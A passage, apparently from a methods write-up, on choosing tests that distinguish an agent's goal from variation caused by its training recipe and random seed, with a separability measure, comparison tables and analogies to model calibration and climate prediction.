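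*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) explains that, in this model, the data may not determine both the simulation's best settings and the discrepancy. Estimates of the settings can therefore be unreasonable, although predictions of the physical system are more robust. A tester should expect a similar problem, because a single surprising score could come from a different goal or from a large discrepancy, and only the tester's prior assumption about the size of the discrepancy distinguishes the two.

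### Choosing tests that recipes do not disturb

The tester can often avoid the problem by picking a better test. A useful measure is the gap between the averages for two goals, divided by the standard deviation of agents with the same goal:

d = |average under A − average under B| / √(σ²_recipe + σ²_seed)

If scores follow normal distributions with the same variance for both goals, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true goal grows by d²/2 on average. The table compares three tests:

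| Test | Gap between goals | Seed SD | Recipe SD | Gap / seed SD | d | Typical odds on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 to 1 |

A tester with only a seed ensemble would choose test 3, the worst of the three, and reject test 2, the best. Hawkins and Sutton found a similar pattern in climate predictions. Warming is greater at high latitudes, but predictions are clearest in the tropics, where models differ less and natural fluctuations are smaller.

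A small pilot with a few very different recipes is enough to find tests like number 3. The tester can sometimes redesign a test to remove a known recipe effect. For example, placing two gems at the same distance cancels the effect of the discount factor.

Good tests matter all the more because making the spread too wide has a cost of its own. Suppose the true standard deviation on test 2 is 0.05, as in the table, but a cautious tester assumes more:

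| Assumed standard deviation | Typical odds on the true goal | Independent tests needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 to 1 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 to 1 | 21 |

Doubling the assumed spread roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. These figures are optimistic, because an agent's recipe often affects its behaviour in the same direction on several tests. Ten levels that differ only in layout may provide little more evidence than one. A tester who needs strong evidence should therefore look for situations where the recipe has different effects or none.
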